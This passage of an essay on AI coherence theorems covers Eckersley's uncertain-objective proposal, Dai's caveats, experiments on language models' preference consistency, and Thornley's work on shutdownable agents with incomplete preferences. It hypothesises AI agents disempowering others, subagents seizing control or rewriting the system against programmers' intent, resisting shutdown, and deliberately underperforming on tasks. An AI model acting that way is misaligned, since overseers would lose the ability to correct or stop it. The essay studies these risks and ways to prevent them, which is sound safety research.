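Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they lead to a contradiction. Suppose we start with the excellent population from the quality condition, make its members better off, and add a very large number of people with very low positive welfare. Dominance addition implies that the result is no worse. If we then move everyone to a level slightly above that of the added people, inequality aversion implies that the result is at least as good, provided the added group is the right size. Finally, we raise everyone a little more but keep their welfare very low, which is an improvement according to egalitarian dominance. This huge population with very low welfare is therefore better than the excellent population, which contradicts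 the quality condition.

A programmer could give up one of the conditions, but Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement about which one to give up. He proposes making the system's objectives uncertain instead. The system could have incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or it could assign a probability to one outcome being better than another, such as 70% for A and 30% for B.

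Uncertainty distributes the conflict among the conditions but doesn't remove it. Eckersley proves that a system with incomplete preferences must leave at least two of the conditions in doubt. If the system instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, its chances of violating each condition must add up to at least 1, because every complete ranking violates at least one of the four. At least one of those chances is therefore 25% or more. For a cycle of n conditions, at least one is 1/n or more.

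Dai's summary of the proposal is partly wrong. He describes an AI that handles moral uncertainty by randomly assigning each decision to a subagent representing some moral theory. Eckersley never mentions subagents. He considers a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote against each other, but rejects it because it still needs an exchange rate between objectives and doesn't escape the impossibility results. His random rule draws an action, with weighted probabilities, from those sufficiently likely to be best. He also suggests having the system take the action most likely to be best if its lead over the next one is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. Dai is right about the comparison with people, since Eckersley says random draws would be closer to how "wise and cautious humans" respond to moral dilemmas.

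The mistake doesn't affect Dai's main point. Unranked pairs violate the completeness axiom, and a system that chooses at random may pay to undo what it did yesterday. Even the rule about the likeliest action can send the taxi passenger in a circle. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/3 to each of these rankings, from best to worst:

1. San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley
2. San Francisco, Berkeley, San Jose
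3. Berkeley, San Jose, San Francisco

Two of the three rankings put San Francisco above Berkeley, two put San Jose above San Francisco, and two put Berkeley above San Jose. Each ride therefore has a 2/3 chance of taking the passenger somewhere better. If the passenger considers one ride at a time, it takes all three and ends up back in Berkeley, unless the rule requires a lead of more than 1/3.

Programmers might want to keep such uncertainty for safety as well as from ignorance. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, because the others might get in the way. He also conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares this with totalitarian politics, which has often been built on moral certainty. He doesn't prove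 either conjecture.

### Whether the agent would stay incoherent

Dai's first caveat to this proposal is that the agent may decide to become coherent anyway, possibly in a way its programmers wouldn't endorse. One subagent could modify the whole system to suit itself, or several could merge into a more coherent agent.

Another invented example shows why they might. An AI controls a reservoir gate. One of its two subagents represents a moral theory that favours keeping the gate open, and the other represents one that favours keeping it closed. The AI makes ten decisions about the gate, and a coin toss before each one determines which subagent is in charge. Moving the gate costs $1, which both subagents would rather save. At each decision, there is a 50% chance that the subagent in charge will want to move the gate, so the expected waste is 10 × 0.5 × $1 = $5.

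The subagents could instead toss the coin once and let the winner make all ten decisions. There is then a 50% chance that the gate has to move once, so the expected waste is 50 cents. Each subagent still gets its way in five of the ten decisions on average, and together they save $4.50.

A cautious subagent might object that it could lose the toss and get nothing. The subagents could instead agree to leave the gate where it is for five decisions, then move it once for the other five. This costs exactly $1 and guarantees each subagent five decisions. Both agreements are better for the subagents than the programmers' design.

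The subagent that wins the first toss could also stage a hostile takeover by using its turn to abolish the tosses. The expected waste would again be 50 cents, but a single theory would dominate the AI, even if its programmers had introduced random choice to prevent that. If each subagent expects the other to try this, it also has a reason to act first.

Eckersley's own design has no subagents to bargain or take over, but a system that tracks its spending might still notice that it was paying to open and close the same gate. He lists research that might settle an uncertain choice as one option for very capable agents. An agent that succeeded would be filling in its missing preferences, possibly with its programmers' approval. Deliberate incoherence looks more vulnerable to self-modification than incoherence from distributional shift or low compute, because the losses can be frequent and obvious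 to an agent able to fix them.

Dai also cautions that incoherence costs money, especially when many AI systems compete. If the costs are high enough, the programmers may have to build a coherent agent even though they would prefer not to. The strength of this pressure depends on how often the moral theories conflict. Losing $4.50 in every ten decisions could ruin a business, but the pressure would be slight if the theories disagreed only once in many thousands of decisions.

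### Burning utility in a bargain

A commenter on Dai's post suggested that the thesis could also be false because a powerful agent might sometimes need to "burn" its own utility to get an edge in bargaining, and that there isn't yet a full theory of this. Someone else asked what burning utility meant. An agent that spends resources in a bargain, or on becoming better at bargaining, is still maximizing utility if that is the best way to get it.

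Suppose two agents are bargaining over how to divide $10, and the first has a reputation for refusing any offer below $4. If the second offers $1, refusing costs the first agent a dollar, which looks pointless to someone who sees only that refusal. Over many bargains, the reputation may be worth far more than a dollar, so the reply handles this case well. It doesn't so easily cover a final bargain that nobody else will hear about. Refusing the dollar there brings no later benefit, although a known commitment to refuse might have discouraged the low offer. Whether the refusal is incoherent depends on whether we judge the agent by that single choice or by the plan it adopted beforehand.

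## Have later arguments and experiments borne out the three ways?

Dai's post gives reasons and examples but no experiments. Researchers have since tested how consistently large language models, the systems behind chatbots, choose between outcomes. These tests are mostly relevant to distributional shift, although nobody designed them for that purpose. Philosophers have argued that one kind of deliberate incoherence need not leave an agent worse off.

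### Language models' preferences in new situations

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They usually asked each question ten times and varied the order of the options. They then fitted a utility to every outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and

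P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The predictions improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the taxi passenger's, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

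Developers probably didn't train these models to compare kayaks with poverty rates, so the results suggest that coherence can spread beyond what training rewarded. That counts against Dai's first way, but fits his caveat that the resulting utility function may be hard to predict. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers presumably didn't intend.

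Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed long software logs before the questions. The utilities stayed highly correlated, but a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes can still occur alongside many reversals of individual preferences. However, *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking moral questions in several phrasings reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing misses. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models answered equivalent questions differently depending on the wording.

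Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes as well as the wording. They took statements from the same list and used a language model to turn each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. If a model chooses A over B, and prefers an improved version A+ to A, it should also choose A+ over B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle. After screening, they had 100 ladders and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A model passed the test for a given ladder and fixed statement if it chose each version at least as often as every worse version.

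Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best was 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they agreed with the ordering that their other choices violated.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If the six steps between versions were independent, a 59.5% pass rate would mean getting each step right about 92% of the time. But the test is lenient towards a model that always chooses the ladder statement, however bad the version, because a flat line passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its results were notably flat, so part of that score may reflect insensitivity to the changes.

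These results give Dai some support, since preferences that look coherent on one set of questions can become inconsistent when the outcomes change slightly. But a model loses nothing by reversing a preference in a questionnaire, so training had no loss to remove. Arbital's thesis is about inconsistencies that hurt the agent and that people could foresee. The only pattern here that people might have foreseen is the broad one that models were less consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which their training texts disagree, than about saving lives and species.

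Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities predict behaviour in a different activity. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

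A panel of other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged the entries. If the models that wrote them cared about the outcomes they had ranked highly, they should have written better when one of those was at stake. Those entries won only 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because entries written with an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The stakes did have some effect, since entries written when winning would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause.

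The models may still be coherent, since they may not have believed in the sponsor or may care about things that weren't on the list. But a utility function that predicts a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how the model does its work, so the coherence in *Utility Engineering* is weaker evidence about agents in new situations than it first appears.

### Inconsistent errors are not violated axioms

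Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. The authors, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. They define

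error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had mixed effects. Larger models in the Qwen3 family had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it tended to stay the same or rise with size, although that trend was noisy. The authors predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

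This is a different sense of "incoherence" from Dai's. If the taxi passenger pays for the same circular trip every day, its behaviour has no variance, so its error-incoherence is zero even though its preferences are cyclic. An agent that is indifferent between several wrong answers and picks one at random can satisfy all four axioms and still have high error-incoherence.

The measure is also a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though its variance halves. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They think their tasks had well-specified goals, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where developers train models towards the wrong objective.

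The paper is still indirectly relevant to Dai's argument. Random errors tend to accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, so consistency on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. Correcting the errors also takes computing power.

### What cheaper computing buys

Averaging several independent answers is a simple way to get more consistent results. When Hägele and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. Averaging 32 answers therefore leaves about a thirty-second of the variance but takes 32 times as much computation. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

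In Ajavi and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, letting a model reason before it answers had a similar effect. The percentages are pass rates on the ladder test.

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. This fits Dai's claim that an agent saving computing power will tolerate more incoherence. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Size alone didn't reliably help either, since Mini did better than Standard both with and without reasoning.

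Dai cautioned that computing would become cheap enough to remove this excuse. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, the taxi passenger's 2-cent check would become cheap enough to be worth running within a year.

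But this estimate concerns the price of performance, which can fall because of better algorithms or smaller models as well as cheaper chips. The reason doesn't matter to an agent deciding whether to run a check, as long as the check gets cheaper. The reason does matter if developers cut costs by removing whatever doesn't improve benchmark scores. Drexler hoped for something like this, but such cuts could leave a model less able to notice its own contradictions.

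The rate also depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* cites another estimate, in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. Nobody seems to have measured the cost of consistency itself.

Dai also doubted that developers would, for the sake of safety, treat computing as more expensive than it is. Developers have shown little restraint in their total spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This is only weak evidence for Dai, because a company can spend heavily overall and still penalize a particular system for using too much computing.

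Full coherence remains unattainable even as computing gets cheaper. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the classical picture of an expected-utility maximizer assumes unlimited computing. Updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computing, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with their length. If an agent has ten options at every step, planning one step further means considering ten times as many sequences, so a tenfold fall in the price of computing pays for only about one more step of exhaustive search. Cheaper computing should remove inconsistencies that are easy to find long before it removes those that take a deep search, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's more modest version of the thesis predicts.

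### Incomplete preferences without losses

Deliberate incoherence seemed unlikely to last because an agent that keeps losing money has a reason to become coherent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid such losses while its preferences remain incomplete.

Thornley's title refers to theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility. He examined the theorems people cite for this and found that none of them shows it. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems. Dutch book arguments, which show how to sell a guaranteed loss to someone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes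 complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley argues that completeness isn't trivial, even though an agent always has to choose something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The difference is easy to miss in experiments. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, count a model as indifferent if it always answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first, but a preferential gap could produce the same answers.

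The money pump against incomplete preferences exploits this insensitivity to small improvements. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It prefers this to the egg alone, but can't rank either option against the album. It may therefore trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but together they cost it a dollar.

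Gustafsson discusses this case in his book and finds the argument against incomplete preferences compelling. Thornley points out that the agent doesn't have to make both trades. It could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would refuse A-minus and keep B.

Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent would keep A if every later option were worse, so if it gives up A, at least one later option is not worse than A. The policy also can't make the agent pass over B for something worse. The policy rules out B only if B is worse than A, and then anything worse than B is also worse than A and ruled out too.

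If Thornley is right, the case for the other axioms is weakened too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, though, while Thornley is asking what advanced machines will do. Sami Petersen worked out a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences and likewise concluded that such agents can avoid dominated strategies.

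One critic in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title was unfair. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem aren't always true. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition from earlier authors. This exchange settles little beyond how a term is used, since the critic's point leaves open whether the assumptions of the coherence theorems hold for machines.

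A reply on LessWrong, *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, gives a counterexample to a precise version of the claim. A player may pass, or pick a whole number. If the number matches a hidden one, the player suffers a loss L, and otherwise gains G. Passing is not a dominated strategy, because any number could turn out to be the hidden one. Yet it doesn't maximize expected utility for any probabilities and utilities. The expected utility of picking k is

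(1 − P(k)) · G − P(k) · L,

which is positive whenever P(k) < G / (G + L). Among infinitely many numbers, some must be at least that improbable, however bad the loss is.

A commenter objected that someone who refuses every good bet just because they might lose still seems to be doing something wrong. The commenter expected undominated strategies to look more like utility maximization as the world becomes more complex relative to the agent's preferences, but nobody in the discussion proved this. The commenter also raised a more practical problem with Thornley's policy, which would require someone who turns down a first suitor and then meets only worse ones to refuse them all. Knowing the offers in advance would prevent this, but real agents seldom know them.

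Expected-utility maximization may not rule out dominated choices either. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, and *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, make this point about Savage's theory. His axioms allow an event with positive probability to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose an act becomes better by 1/n in the nth piece. The act is now better everywhere in the event, but its expected utility hasn't changed, because for any small amount, only finitely many pieces improve by more than that amount, and together those pieces have probability zero.

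An agent could therefore satisfy Savage's axioms and choose the worse act. The problem depends on infinitely many possibilities, so it probably matters little for actual machines. The LessWrong post describes its implications for AI alignment as speculative. But the problem further weakens the supposed equivalence between maximizing expected utility and avoiding dominated strategies.

This undermines the inference that an agent maximizes expected utility if it makes no visible blunders like the taxi passenger's. It doesn't refute the modest version of Yudkowsky's thesis, because an agent that follows Thornley's policy makes no such blunders.

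### Training agents to accept shutdown

Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off. The agent would have preferences between outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in both. If it stops on Monday either way, it prefers collecting three coins to two. But it has no preference between two coins with a Monday shutdown and five with a Friday shutdown. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown or bring it forward.

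In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button to delay their shutdown. Each run was scored by the share of coins the agent collected out of those available in a run of that length, so longer runs with more coins had no advantage. The reward also fell when the agent kept choosing the same length. The best policy was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible each time, and the agents learned to do roughly that.

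These agents couldn't rewrite themselves, so the experiment doesn't test Dai's worry that an incoherent agent might make itself coherent. Thornley's policy removes one motive for doing so, since it keeps the agent's incoherence from causing losses, but the agent could still gain by becoming coherent.

Suppose an agent has incomplete preferences because it accepts an offer only if two subagents both approve. Half the offers give the first subagent 3 points and take 1 from the second, and the other half do the reverse. The agent refuses them all and never loses anything. If the subagents agreed to accept every offer, each would gain an average of 1 point per offer. They could do this by adopting a fixed exchange rate between their interests, which would fill in the agent's missing preferences.

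This pressure could affect shutdown, depending on how the agent represents the gap. If it treated early and late shutdown as competing interests, a similar bargain could give it a preference about when to stop, which Thornley wants to prevent. Competition between developers seems a smaller threat here than in Dai's example of an AI that switches between moral theories, because an agent with no preference about when it stops can still work efficiently while it runs.
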